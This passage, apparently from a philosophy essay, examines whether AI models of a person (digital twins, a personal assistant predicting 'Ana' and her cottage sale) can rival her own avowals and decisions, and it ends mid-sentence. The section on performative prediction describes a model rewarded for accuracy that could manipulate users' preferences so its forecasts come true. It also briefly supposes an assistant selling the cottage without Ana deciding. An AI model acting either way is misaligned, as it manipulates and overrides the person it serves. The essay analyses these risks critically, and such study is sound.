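A stricter test is whether a twin can predict answers to questions unlike those it has seen. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report such a test of existing twins, each based on one American's answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier study, these twins had a normalised accuracy of 88%, but that study had not checked whether demographic facts alone would predict answers as well. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as politics, privacy and hiring, and compared their responses with their twins' on 164 measures.

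The accuracy score measured how close a twin's answers were to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is one step off out of a possible six and scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, the language model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and the model with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. The difference between 0.746 and 0.748 was not statistically significant, so hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions.

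They did help the model to tell people apart. For each measure, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the humans' answers and the twins', which shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for those with only demographic facts. Correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't. For example, if two people's true answers are 2 and 4, a model that predicts 3 for both is off by one each time. So is a model that predicts 3 and 5, but it puts the two people in the right order.

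Overall, the twins' answers resembled the generic language model's more than those of the people they modeled, and they varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 measures. Other language models did no better. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Their answers were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they modeled, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. If that tendency is general, a twin might overestimate how happy a person would be to let software act without asking.

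Differences between the studies may help explain why Park's models did well while Peng's twins did so badly. The scores aren't directly comparable, because one counts exact matches and the other measures distance. The General Social Survey also asks about subjects such as religion and family, on which people tend to have settled views that come up in a long interview. Park's revised paper uses a newer language model, which may account for some of the difference. Peng and colleagues add that Park's early correlations were higher partly because Park's team calculated them across the questions that one person answered. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which statements most people agree with, even with little information about the individual.

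*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly reports that when language models predicted people's scores on personality questionnaires from text those people had written, many predictions stayed close to the population average. This kept the average error low, because most people score near the average, but such predictions were little use for anyone who didn't. Only a few combinations of model and trait did clearly better.

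### Right about the group and wrong about the person

Companies and researchers often want to know what a population thinks, and a model can predict that well without predicting individuals' choices well. Suppose 100 people own cottages like Ana's and 60 of them would accept the offer. A model that predicts 60 acceptances has the total right, but it could still be wrong about 80 of the owners. This would happen if it predicted that all 40 who would refuse will accept and that 40 of the 60 who would accept will refuse.

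*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that makes predictions only about groups. On survey questions it had not seen, about 4.5% of respondents would have to be moved to a different answer for its predictions to match the real results. If the national figure had been used as the prediction for every group, 5.6% would have to be moved. The system uses no interviews or individual records, so these results don't measure how well it would predict any one person's answers.

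Peng's twins were also somewhat more useful for predicting groups than individuals. The twins' average answer to a question was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. The researchers estimated that a survey of ten people would get about as close.

### When the model and today's answer disagree

A model can have a normalised accuracy of 1 and still miss every time a person changes their mind. Suppose the assistant stores Ana's first 100 answers and repeats them as its predictions. Two weeks later, she changes 20 of her answers. The stored answers match 80 of her new ones, and she has repeated 80 of her old ones, so the normalised accuracy is 80/80, or 1.

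The score can also go above 1. Suppose Ana has a stable view on every yes-or-no question but ticks the wrong box one time in ten. If she answers the questions twice, her answers will agree 82% of the time, because she ticks the right box both times in 81% of cases and the wrong box both times in 1%. A model that always predicted her real view would match 90% of her answers, for a score of about 1.1. Retesting therefore doesn't separate carelessness from a change of mind, though a model should treat them in opposite ways.

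If the model predicts "keep" and Ana says "sell", it has failed to predict her answer, but it could still be right about what she wants. She may be tired, or trying to please someone, and the model may have years of evidence that she loves the place. But she may also have heard that morning that the roof will cost twice as much as she thought. A prediction based on her past messages won't account for that, however accurate the model was on earlier questions. She may also have had no view until someone asked, in which case neither the model nor anyone else could have been right about what she already wanted.

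The practical response is to tell her about the disagreement and ask again, so that she can correct a slip or explain what has changed. Saying "In March you told me you wanted to keep it" would be better than saying "You want to keep it", because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people sometimes go along with a false account of what they chose. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people may even like the rejected option more afterwards.

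All of this evidence concerns asking as a way to find something out. It gives the assistant good reason to call Ana about the cottage, because current digital twins are poor at predicting answers to new questions and have shown no advantage in predicting choices about money. Better models could weaken that reason, but the call is also meant to get Ana to decide and to obtain her permission, and none of these studies tested either purpose.

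## Avowals as expressions and as decisions

Some philosophers deny that a person's authority about her own mind comes from knowing more about it than others do. If they are right, a model that knew Ana's mind better than she does would not thereby take over her authority. Expressivists compare "I want to go home" with a tired guest's sigh, and our trust in the sigh doesn't depend on the guest having good evidence about himself. Others compare avowals with decisions, which also don't report what a person has found out.

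### Voicing a want

Philosophers often trace expressivism to Ludwig Wittgenstein. It starts from wordless behaviour, such as crying from pain, yawning when tired or reaching for a beer when you want one. On the simplest version, "I am in pain" is a learned substitute for crying and expresses pain as crying does. Nobody asks a crying child for evidence, and his crying can't be false, because it makes no claim.

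Byrne, in *Review Essay of Dorit Bar-On's Speaking My Mind*, finds this version hopeless. A patient who tells a doctor about a sharp pain in her knee has said something true or false, which she wouldn't have done by clutching the knee. An avowal can also be part of a longer sentence, such as "If I'm feeling sick, then I'm trying to disguise it", where a groan couldn't take its place. And if Ana's "I want to sell" were neither true nor false, it couldn't contradict a model's report that she wants to keep the cottage.

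Dorit Bar-On, in *Speaking My Mind* (2004), keeps the comparison with natural expressions but accepts that avowals are true or false. On her view, which she calls neo-expressivism, the sentence "I want to go home" is true if the speaker wants to go home, but the act of saying it resembles a sigh. An excited person may clap, shout "This is so great!" or say "I'm so excited". Only the last describes their state, but all three come directly from the excitement, and they don't have to discover that they are excited before they speak. Anyone who asked for their evidence would therefore misunderstand what they were doing.

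Bar-On adds that avowals are safe from certain mistakes. A model might correctly detect that somebody wants to sell but confuse Ana's messages with her sister's. When Ana avows that she wants to sell, she can't be right that somebody wants to and wrong only about who. Byrne replies that immunity to one kind of mistake doesn't guarantee being right. Someone who guesses a phone number can't misread the phone book, but that doesn't make his guess more likely to be right.

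Bar-On still has to explain why hearers presume that avowals are true. When Jenny says "I really want the teddy!", hearers take her to be voicing a want. She can't voice a want unless she has it, and her words name the want she is voicing, so hearers take what she says to be true. Byrne objects that hearers who presume that Jenny is voicing her want have already presumed that she has one, and Bar-On doesn't explain why they should. "I see a red cardinal" can also come straight from seeing the bird, yet nobody makes the same presumption when an overconfident birdwatcher says it.

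Parrott asks why the attitude a speaker expresses should be the one her words name. "I believe you are drinking too much" names a belief, but it may express a wish that a friend would look after himself. Bar-On answers that people have the capacity to find the right words for their present states. Children may well acquire this capacity as they learn to speak, but Parrott objects that the right to be believed would then depend on how people happen to learn language.

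Crispin Wright also has doubts about expressivism. In *Expression and Self-Knowledge* (2023), Bar-On defends her view against his criticisms, and Wright proposes a pluralist view that doesn't rely on a single explanation. Wright (2012), in *Knowledge of Our Own Minds and Meanings*, had already asked whether philosophers should start from the practice of avowing or from the thoughts behind it. Expressivism naturally explains the practice, but people also know thoughts they haven't voiced. If Ana is bored at dinner and too polite to say so, she still knows that she wants to go home, and an account of how people speak doesn't obviously explain how she knows.

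The sense of expression that matters most to Bar-On is the one in which a person expresses her own state by intentionally doing something because of it. A predictor's report can't be an expression in this sense, because Ana doesn't do anything when the assistant outputs "Ana wants to sell". Bar-On also recognises a causal sense, in which a grimace expresses the pain that produced it. The difference between a prediction and an avowal is less clear in this sense, since Ana's wish to get rid of the cottage led her to write the complaints from which the model learned. But the same wish might lead her friend to remark that Ana wants to sell, and his remark wouldn't be an avowal.

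A listener who needs only the truth about what Ana wants doesn't need her to express it. A grimace is informative because people who aren't in pain seldom grimace, and a sufficiently good brain scan would be just as informative. The listener also has to rely on Ana really having the want she seems to voice. Bar-On accepts that a patient can express pain by crying "Ow!" when the dentist's instrument hasn't hurt him at all. Expressivism does explain well why a friend might ask the assistant's developers how it knows what Ana wants, when it would be odd to ask Ana how she knows.

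### Making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran agrees that avowals don't rest on evidence about oneself, but he rejects expressivism. He thinks avowals state facts the speaker knows, and that she often knows them because she has made up her mind.

"I don't know what I want" can mean two things. A person may have a definite desire that she hasn't identified, so she faces what Moran calls a theoretical question and has to discover the answer. Or she may not have formed a desire yet, in which case her question is deliberative and she answers it by deciding. Someone wondering what to wear tomorrow is usually trying to decide, not to detect an intention she already has. The weather forecast is relevant, but after reading it she still has to choose.

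Ana can treat "Do I want to sell?" as a deliberative question by considering whether selling is worth wanting, given the money, the roof and her brother. If she concludes that it is, she will normally want to sell. She would consider the same things if she followed Byrne's rule for finding out what one wants, but on his theory she would then infer a fact about herself. On Moran's theory, she comes to have the desire by reaching the conclusion, so she doesn't need to look for it afterwards.

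This doesn't mean that people can want things at will. Moran describes a man who concludes that he wants to cancel a trip to Isfahan until he can stay longer than a week. His desire depends on his reasons, and if he stopped believing them, he couldn't keep the desire by an act of will. He might be able to maintain it by other means, with drugs or the help of friends, but he would then be working on himself as he might work on somebody else. Moran compares this to pinching oneself, where the person is active but the pain is still something that happens to him.

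### Ana reads her forecast aloud

Moran distinguishes knowing one's mind from making up one's mind by imagining a person who can only do the first. In Heal's (2004) discussion of his book, this person makes extremely reliable psychoanalytic-style diagnoses of herself without conscious thought. Her reports are immediate, and Moran grants that they could be so accurate and complete that nobody could challenge them. Yet she may not endorse any of the attitudes she reports, and her authority about them is like the authority she could have about another person's attitudes.

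Something similar happens in therapy. A patient may learn from good evidence that she feels betrayed by a parent who has died, yet when she thinks about the parent, she doesn't believe she was betrayed. If someone tells her that the feeling is groundless, she can agree and add that she still has it. Her report is true, but she couldn't have reached it by thinking about her parent, and new facts about the parent might not change what she feels. Moran says that the information might as well be about someone else. A therapist would want her to acknowledge the feeling as her own, not just accept the interpretation intellectually.

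Suppose a friend asks Ana what she wants to do about the cottage. She opens the assistant on her phone and reads out its prediction, "I want to sell the cottage." If the prediction is correct, what she has said is true. But if her friend asks why she wants to sell, she can only cite her old messages and the model's track record, whereas if she had made up her mind she would talk about the cost of a new roof. And if her friend told her that a new roof would cost half of what she fears, she would have to check the assistant again to find out whether she still wants to sell.

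Her friend has learned what she wants, but he could have read the screen himself. If he only needs the information, the forecast is as good as an avowal. But he can't discuss the sale with her, because nothing he says will affect her answer until she starts to think about the sale herself. Reading the forecast might prompt her to do that. She might recognise the want immediately and say "Yes, I do", and then she would be speaking for herself, even though the model had helped.

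Moran argues that diagnosis could never completely replace avowal. A therapist may treat a client's remarks about his grandmother's death merely as data. If the client says he isn't sure what he feels, the therapist can treat that as data too, since he may be sure after all. But if the client had to treat all his own conclusions this way, he couldn't reason. He might work out that avoiding the tunnel saves time and still have to wait for evidence about whether he believed it. His words would also become worse evidence, because they showed what he thought only as long as he meant them.

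Ana's model also depends on this. It learned from years of messages in which she said what she thought, and it would have learned much less if she had been reading out forecasts instead. But this shows only that the model needed her avowals in the past, and it could still work without one tonight.

### The umpire and the scoreboard

Moran is mainly interested in self-knowledge. Parrott uses the same idea to explain why hearers defer to avowals and why this deference differs from their trust in experts. He notes, for example, that citing evidence makes a mechanic more credible but can make a person less credible about her own attitudes. He considers an apparent exception, a woman who says she must be afraid of spiders because her heart races and her palms sweat. He replies that he only has to explain why citing evidence ever makes an avowal less credible. He thinks it does so because it suggests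 that the speaker is observing her attitude, when she would normally be determining it.

Someone who thinks first-person authority is only knowledge could explain this difference too. People who cite evidence about their own beliefs may do so because their usual, better way of knowing them has failed. Passengers would similarly suspect a broken speedometer if their driver started working out his speed from the lampposts.

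The other difference is that equally good mechanics share their authority, but Ayer's telepath wouldn't share Ana's. Parrott explains this by comparing the speaker to a baseball umpire. Fans and computers may be better placed to detect whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, but the umpire's judgement makes it a strike. Ana's brother may likewise understand her finances better than she does, but his concluding that selling is worth wanting doesn't give her the desire to sell, whereas her concluding it normally does.

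Ana can have this power without exercising it. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker remarks that he believes he is wearing pants and can hardly imagine having to consider the question. Parrott points out that Shoemaker would still give up the belief at once if he noticed he wasn't wearing any. Parrott thinks that when people avow an attitude that responds to their reasons like this, they express their authority over it, much as a general does when he says where his troops are. Hearers are entitled to trust Ana about whether she wants to sell because that is up to her.

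The comparison between Ana and an umpire works less well when either makes a mistake. An umpire's bad call still counts because the rules make it binding, but no rule ensures that Ana's desires follow her judgement. If she concludes that selling is worth wanting and then feels dread whenever an estate agent rings, she may not actually want to sell.

The comparison also allows for a predictor. Spectators could learn the count from a scoreboard that always matched the umpire's calls, although the scoreboard never called a pitch. Ayer's telepath is like the scoreboard. He is right about Ana because of what she has concluded, but her conclusion doesn't depend on what he detects. In this sense, Ana is the final authority, as Ayer claims, though her word is no more likely to be true than the telepath's.

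### Hunger, tea and the cottage

Many wants don't follow judgement. Parrott excludes sensations from his account, and Moran makes an exception for desires such as hunger and the wish to sleep, which people feel regardless of their judgement. He compares such a desire to a broken leg or an obstacle in the road, a fact the person has to deal with. Wanting to change jobs or learn French, however, depends on beliefs about what makes these things desirable, and someone who gives up the beliefs usually loses the desire. Moran thinks most of the desires people act on are like this, even if they never deliberated about them.

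If first-person authority came from knowledge, Ana would have more authority about wanting tea than about wanting the cottage. If it comes from making up her mind, she has more authority about wanting the cottage, since thinking about the merits of tea won't make her thirsty. Both explanations could be correct for different wants. A predictor could then compete with her on equal terms about cravings, because she can't decide to want a cigarette at ten o'clock and can only wait to see whether she does.

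But people's wants often mix judgement and feeling. Someone who says "I want to go home" may have decided to leave after checking the time of the last train, or may simply be homesick. Ana could accept every argument for selling and still long to keep the place. Her judgement might then determine what she does, but not everything she wants.

### Saying it and living up to it

The desires that do follow judgement raise a different difficulty, because they may not last. In *Elusive reasons*, Lawlor draws on research in social psychology to argue that people can author an attitude and still lack authority when they say they have it. According to Bortolotti's *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving*, the research suggests that after people deliberate explicitly or justify themselves, they report attitudes that fit neither their earlier attitudes nor their later behaviour.

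Ana might go through her accounts, write out the arguments and sincerely conclude that she wants to sell, yet turn away two buyers over the next month. The price and the roof are easy to list, but what it is like to arrive there on the first warm evening of the year is harder to write down. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking survey were wrong only about why they had chosen a pair. Ana's mistake would be a more serious problem for Moran, because she did what he says people do to form a desire, and what she then announced was a poor guide to her behaviour, perhaps worse than the prediction of a model trained on her old messages.

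Lawlor concludes that avowals have authority at least partly because they reliably express the attitudes that govern a person's further choices and behaviour. But if Ana's avowals have authority because they are a good guide to what she will do, a model that predicts her behaviour better could have more authority. Moran can reply that deliberation has failed if its conclusion doesn't become what the person actually wants, and that nobody could deliberate while expecting it to fail every time. Deliberation could still fail often, though, and only experiments can show how often it does.

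A better reply, from McGeer (2007) in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, is that people can make their avowals reliable. Others need to know what to expect from them and hold them to what they say, so people learn to hold themselves to it too. If Ana says that she wants to sell and then turns buyers away, her friends can fairly ask her to explain. She may withdraw the statement, apologise for it, or start to behave like someone who wants to sell. McGeer rejects what she calls the "reporter-predictor model", on which people who avow their attitudes are observing themselves and forecasting their behaviour.

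A forecast and an avowal therefore call for different corrections when Ana's behaviour doesn't fit them. If a model predicted that she wants to sell and she acts as if she doesn't, its developers should look for an error. But she can correct her behaviour if she herself said that she wants to sell. A buyer who hears her say so has some reason to expect her to cooperate, partly because she has her own word to live up to. A forecast she has never seen gives her no such reason to cooperate.

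McGeer thinks Moran underestimates how much work it takes to think and act in line with one's judgements. Moran holds that when a person's reasoning has led her to a desire, she needs to do nothing more to acquire it, and that if she has to manage herself into having a desire, she is alienated from it. McGeer replies that believing something takes more than judging it true, because a belief is also a disposition to think, feel and act in many ways. A trainee pilot may know that her bodily sensations can mislead her and that she should trust her instruments, yet still follow her sensations under stress. A warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot helps her act on her own judgement.

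McGeer's main example is the Reverend Farebrother in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. He loves Mary Garth but has agreed to speak to her on behalf of Fred Vincy, a younger man who also loves her. When Fred is tempted back to gambling, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin himself, knowing he could then win Mary. He confesses this to Fred, partly because he expects the confession to keep him to his original intention. By Moran's standard, someone who has to manage himself this way falls short of full rational autonomy, but McGeer admires Farebrother's method. Nicholas Bulstrode, a banker in the same novel, wants whatever his reasoning tells him to want and doesn't have to manage himself this way. But his craving for importance has corrupted his reasoning, and he still thinks of himself as God's instrument while he lies and cheats.

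If McGeer is right, a personal model could support Ana's authority, as the co-pilot supports the pilot's. In April, it might remind her that every spring she decides to sell and by June she changes her mind. Moran agrees that someone known to vacillate may have to acknowledge her record before she can speak with confidence. Ana could wait until June before telling a buyer anything, or tell him now that she will sell and ask her sister to hold her to it.

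### Foreseeing what she will conclude

On these accounts, a predictor could still foresee how Ana will make up her mind. If her desires follow her reasons, someone who knows those reasons may even find the desires easier to predict than her cravings. Moran can accept this, because Ana would still have to make up her mind. Similarly, an umpire still has to make the next call, even though a spectator who knows the umpire's habits can often predict it.

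If Ana has never thought about selling, however, she has no desire that the model could report at nine o'clock. It can only predict the desire she would form by considering the sale. And if she trusted the model so much that she waited for its output and never considered the sale, she would reach no conclusion that it could predict.

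## Predicting a choice and making it

Suppose Ana does wait for the output and believes it. She now expects to accept the offer, but she still hasn't decided to accept it. Hieronymi illustrates the difference between expecting and deciding with an imagined psychology experiment in which neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control a student volunteer's thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. But this belief won't make her walk. For her to walk intentionally, rather than just have her legs move, the neuroscientists must also make her decide to walk. When she does decide, it will be because the sun is out or she needs some exercise, not because the evidence shows that she will walk.

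Hieronymi credits the distinction to G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Stuart Hampshire's *Freedom of the Individual* (1965). Anscombe pointed out that "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention, although the two sentences have the same grammar. Hieronymi takes from Hampshire the idea that people can form a view of their own future in two ways, from evidence or from reasons for acting.

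Some philosophers influenced by Kant say that the two routes belong to separate standpoints, so a person must set predictions aside while she decides. Hieronymi thinks this goes too far. The student might set off early because she expects to walk anyway and would rather not wait. Ana might accept over the soup because she expects to accept by midnight and wants to enjoy her dinner.

### Whether Ana can predict a choice while making it

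A stronger claim is that nobody can predict her own choice while she is still making it. Carl Ginet argued in 1962 that a person can't know what she will decide before she decides, because deciding is how she comes to know what she will do. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi went further and held that a person who is deliberating can't rationally assign even a probability to her own choice. Levi wrote that "deliberation crowds out prediction". On their view, other people may still think it 70% likely that Ana will accept, and Ana may assign probabilities to choices she isn't yet considering.

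One of Spohn's arguments is that people's bets on their own choices don't reveal any probability of making them. If Ana pays £40 for a ticket that returns £100 if it rains, she should think rain more than 40% likely. A ticket that costs £900 and returns £960 would also gain her £60, but she would need to be about 94% sure of rain. If both tickets instead pay out when she accepts the offer for the cottage, she can make sure of winning by accepting. Either ticket then simply adds £60 to what she gains by selling, and the odds no longer matter.

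Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), replies that bets are a poor guide to probabilities when they interfere with the outcome. He is confident every evening that he will fall asleep. If someone offered him a million dollars to fall asleep, he would still be awake at five in the morning, but that doesn't mean he lacks confidence on ordinary nights.

Levi's main argument is about principles of choice, which are supposed to separate acceptable options from unacceptable ones. He thinks a rational person who assigned probabilities to her options would have to be certain of choosing rationally. She would then regard only the acceptable options as possible, so the principles would have nothing to rule out. Hájek answers that a rational person may doubt her own rationality. Even if she doesn't, she may need time to work out which option is rational. She can also be certain that she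 will order red wine while still being able to order white.

Banning these probabilities would have odd consequences too. Someone choosing between jobs at two universities may hear that one has raised its offer by $10,000. He is now more likely to go there, and Hájek sees no reason why he shouldn't think so before he has finished deliberating. The ban would also extend to the probabilities of other events. If Hájek believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, he can't assign a probability to her worrying without assigning the same one to his going. Some theories use such probabilities to explain deliberation. Brian Skyrms models it as a process in which a person repeatedly raises the probability of the options that look better, until she settles on one.

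Hájek's objections are convincing, but they don't affect the more modest claim that someone deciding what to do can't sensibly count a prediction of her choice for or against making it. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, considers someone who wakes up and judges that she will probably stay in bed. If she took this as a reason to get up, and it persuaded her, she would no longer be likely to stay in bed and her reason would disappear. Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, describes the disputed thesis as one about what a person may take into account while deliberating, rather than whether she has a probability for her choice at all. Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that the disagreement is largely about terminology or depends on the model of deliberation one uses.

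Ana can therefore still be undecided while thinking it 70% likely that she will accept. Unlike the roof and her brother, that estimate isn't a consideration for or against accepting. At most, it gives her a reason to stop deliberating.

### Certain but undecided

Hieronymi also rejects the idea that certainty about a choice leaves no room for making it. Her counterexamples are "happy cases", in which a person is certain she will do what she thinks she should do. Someone may be certain that she will marry her partner, for the same reasons that her best friend is certain of it. An opponent could say that she is certain only because she has already decided, so Hieronymi describes another case in which the certainty comes from somebody else. A woman is wondering whether to adopt a child, and her best friend, whose judgement she trusts completely, is sure that she will. But the decision is complicated,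 and the woman doesn't yet see the reasons for adopting in the way her friend expects her to. As those reasons gradually persuade her, she doesn't have to put the prediction out of her mind, and if anything she will be struck by how well her friend knows her.

A person can even be certain of a future decision that goes against her present one. In another of Hieronymi's examples, someone pays the neuroscientists to make her decide every morning at 7:30 to go for a walk. One cold morning she loses her resolve and decides to stay on the couch. She is still confident that the neuroscientists will change her mind, and at 7:30 she thinks she may as well go.

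Hieronymi argues that an outcome can be certain and still depend on what a person decides, so deliberating about it need not be pointless. The woman in the adoption case is certain of the outcome, but it wouldn't happen if she just waited for it. By contrast, someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of dying from it whatever she does. She is uncertain about the outcome, but she can only plan around it.

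The cottage differs from the walk and the adoption because the assistant can sell it without Ana deciding anything. If the assistant did so, a forecast that Ana would decide to accept tonight would be false, but a forecast that she would accept if asked could still be true.

### Pierre's excuse

When things go well, people predict that they will do what they think they should. When they predict that they will do something they think they shouldn't, the prediction can become an excuse. White imagines a friend who has come into money and says that he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only making a prediction. Berislav Marušić calls this "epistemic evasion", which means using evidence to settle a question that one should settle by deciding what to do.

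White agrees that something is wrong with the gambler's attitude but thinks people sometimes have to plan for their own failings. Someone who expects to say something cruel if she rings her mother on Mother's Day may do better to send an email. She can admit that the cruelty would be her own fault while recognising that she might not keep a resolution to be kind during the call.

White then describes Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he decides he may as well reveal it now, when it would improve his standing with a popular crowd. Like sending the email, this avoids the worst outcome, which for Pierre is betraying his friend and gaining nothing. If people should simply choose whatever has the highest expected value given their likely future behaviour, Pierre's reasoning seems as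 good as the email sender's.

According to White, the difference is that the phone call would have been wrong because it would have hurt the mother's feelings, and the email avoids that. But revealing the secret later would be wrong because it would betray the friend, and revealing it now doesn't avoid that. Popularity was never a good enough reason to betray the friend, and Pierre can't make it one by predicting that he will betray her anyway. White therefore proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint", which allows people to use predictions of their own failings to limit the damage, but not to gain something they would have had to give up if they were better people.

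The constraint doesn't depend on whether Pierre is selfish. White thinks he would still be wrong to reveal the secret to cheer somebody up. But he might be justified in revealing it now if he would otherwise blurt it out later, when doing so would harm his friend much more. Hieronymi largely agrees, though she finds the fault in the reasons Pierre acts on, while White stresses Pierre's attitude to a flaw in his own character.

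The constraint doesn't rule out every bad excuse. White's example is Patty, who is trying to give up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because she will probably start again and keeping it would save her $10. A stronger person could save money too, so Patty isn't exploiting her weakness to gain something that a stronger person would have to forgo. Yet keeping the packet makes her more likely to fail. White is unsure whether this calls for another constraint or whether the greater risk of relapse is enough to explain what is wrong.

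Suppose Ana has promised her brother one more summer at the cottage, and the model predicts that she will break her promise by July. She could responsibly warn him tonight so he has time to make other plans. But if she sells the cottage tonight because the price is good and she will break the promise anyway, she is reasoning like Pierre. A highly accurate model would make this excuse more tempting because its prediction would be hard to dispute.

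### Reading Ana the forecast

Ana may also change her mind because she has heard the forecast. Suppose she dislikes being predictable. If the assistant tells her that she will accept with probability *p*, she accepts with probability 0.9 − 0.6*p*. On hearing a forecast of 80%, she becomes only 42% likely to accept. If the assistant had announced 42% instead, she would have been 64.8% likely to accept. An announcement stays true only if it equals the probability that results from hearing it:

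*p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, so 1.6*p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5625.

This figure depends on how Ana reacts to forecasts as well as on what she thinks of the offer. If she had heard no forecast, she might have been 80% likely to accept. A forecast of 80% would then have been correct if the assistant didn't tell her about it, and a forecast of 56.25% only if it did.

If Ana's response varies continuously with *p*, at least one announcement will stay true. But suppose she always accepts on hearing a figure below 50% and always refuses on hearing 50% or more. Then any figure the assistant announces will be wrong. A flat "yes" or "no" would also be wrong if she always did the opposite of what the assistant predicted.

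The assistant could still try to predict such a person's choice in secret. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the possibility that secret predictions would sometimes fail too, because nobody can always predict what a free person will do, even with full information about her and when she doesn't choose at random. This limit would apply to everybody's predictions, whereas Levi's thesis restricts only what people can predict about themselves.

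Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, had argued for a claim of this kind. He imagines a "contrapredictive" chooser, who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets. She knows everything the predictor knows about her and has time to work out what it implies. If it implies that she will accept, she will realise this and refuse. The predictor's information must therefore imply either a false prediction or no prediction. Allowing for her contrariness doesn't help the predictor, because she can repeat that reasoning too and act against its conclusion.

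Scriven adds that she could also defeat a prediction about how often she will choose something. If the prediction was *r*%, she could choose it (100 − *r*)% of the time. But that rule fails when the prediction is 50%, because 100 − 50 is also 50. To make every such prediction false, she would need a rule with a jump in it, like Ana's switch from accepting to refusing at 50%.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, object that Scriven assumes, without saying so, that both sides can finish their calculations. To predict a contrapredictive Ana, the model has to work out what she will do, which includes her attempt to work out what the model will predict. The more calculation either can do, the more the other has to do. For any given chooser, there could be a model powerful enough to predict her, and for any given model, there could be a chooser powerful enough to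 defeat it. It doesn't follow that there could be a model and a chooser that can both finish when matched against each other, and Scriven's argument needs such a pair. If the model can't finish, it has failed only for lack of computing power, and if Ana can't finish, she never finds out which prediction to contradict.

This objection is persuasive, but it applies only to predictions kept secret from Ana. If the assistant reads out its forecast, she can contradict it without calculating anything. If she would contradict any forecast she heard, even a perfect predictor could not announce a true one. It could correctly predict that she would refuse on hearing "yes" and accept on hearing "no", but it could not tell her all of this.

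### Predictions that make themselves true

Few people are as contrary as Scriven's chooser. If Ana were very suggestible instead, she might accept on hearing "yes" and refuse on hearing "no". Either announcement would then come true, and the assistant would decide what happened to the cottage by choosing which one to make.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people choose differently when they believe that an AI has predicted their choice. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box contained $1. They were told that the second contained $3 if the AI had predicted they would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second. In the first study, 41% of people took only the second box, compared with 26% when a random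 wheel determined its contents. In a larger study, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and 15% with a random process. The AI hadn't predicted anything, and nobody heard a prediction before choosing.

In another of their studies, 201 people made the choice five times and learned the supposed prediction after each round. The prediction was always one box for some of them and always both for the rest. The predictions' overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because participants changed their choices. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payments offer a simpler explanation. The rise came from the group always predicted to take both boxes, whose second box was always empty. Anyone in that group who took only the second box got nothing, and so had a good reason to take both next time. Ana's price doesn't depend on what the model predicted, so these experiments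 are only weak evidence of how she would react.

A "performative prediction" is one that affects what it predicts. Sharadin, in *Predicting and Preferring*, argues that such predictions create a moral problem when developers reward a model only for accuracy. Developers can correct an inaccurate prediction by changing the model, but the prediction would also become accurate if the world changed to match it. For example, a forecast of three degrees of global warming would be more likely to come true if people burned more carbon. A climate model can't burn carbon, but a model of people's preferences can affect those preferences if people see its output. Recommendation systems already do this by showing people more of what the systems predict they will like, since people tend to grow fonder of things they see often.

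Suppose Ana would be equally likely to sell or keep the cottage if she heard no forecast. If she hears that she will sell, she sells 80% of the time, and if she hears that she will keep it, she keeps it 60% of the time. A model rewarded for accurate announcements would do best by always announcing that she will sell. Its 80% accuracy would look like insight into her preferences, although much of it would come from influencing her.

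Sharadin illustrates the problem with this by imagining a doctor whose software, Happy Patient, has predicted that a patient would prefer radiation to surgery. When the patient asks for surgery, the doctor suggests that the patient look at some gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps, because the disagreement is lowering the software's accuracy score.

Sharadin objects to shaping people's preferences as a means of making predictions more accurate. He doesn't rule out all influence on what people want, which would be too strict because telling someone what she prefers may make her prefer it. Before developers test a model on patients, he wants them to show that it has no incentive to shape preferences for accuracy's sake, but he knows of no established way to show this.

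By "incentive" he means only that shaping preferences would improve the model's score. Training might not produce a model that does so. If developers train and test a model on a fixed set of Ana's old messages, its predictions can't affect the answers that determine its score. The danger arises when Ana hears the predictions and the developers use her later choices to score or retrain the model. The danger is less direct when a model predicts the wishes of incapacitated patients, the case that concerns Sharadin. An unconscious patient can't react to a prediction, although one she saw earlier might have influenced her.

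Ana's developers could reduce the danger by having the model store each forecast before anyone asks her, and by scoring only forecasts she hadn't heard when she answered. The assistant could then call her, let her decide, and show her the forecast afterwards if she was curious. Some danger would remain, because forecasts she saw last month could still affect what she decides tonight.

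## Whether choosing creates the preference

A forecast that Ana never sees can't influence her, but it only describes what she would choose, which may not be anything she wants yet. In the examples so far, she has usually had some feelings about selling the cottage. Suppose instead that she has never considered it. She inherited the cottage in her twenties, spends three weeks there every August and pays the repair bills without complaint. When the offer arrives, the model correctly predicts that she would think about it for ten minutes on the phone and then accept.

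On the constitutive view, choosing or avowing can make it the case that a person wants something, instead of reporting that she already did. Someone who holds this view can argue against selling without a call:

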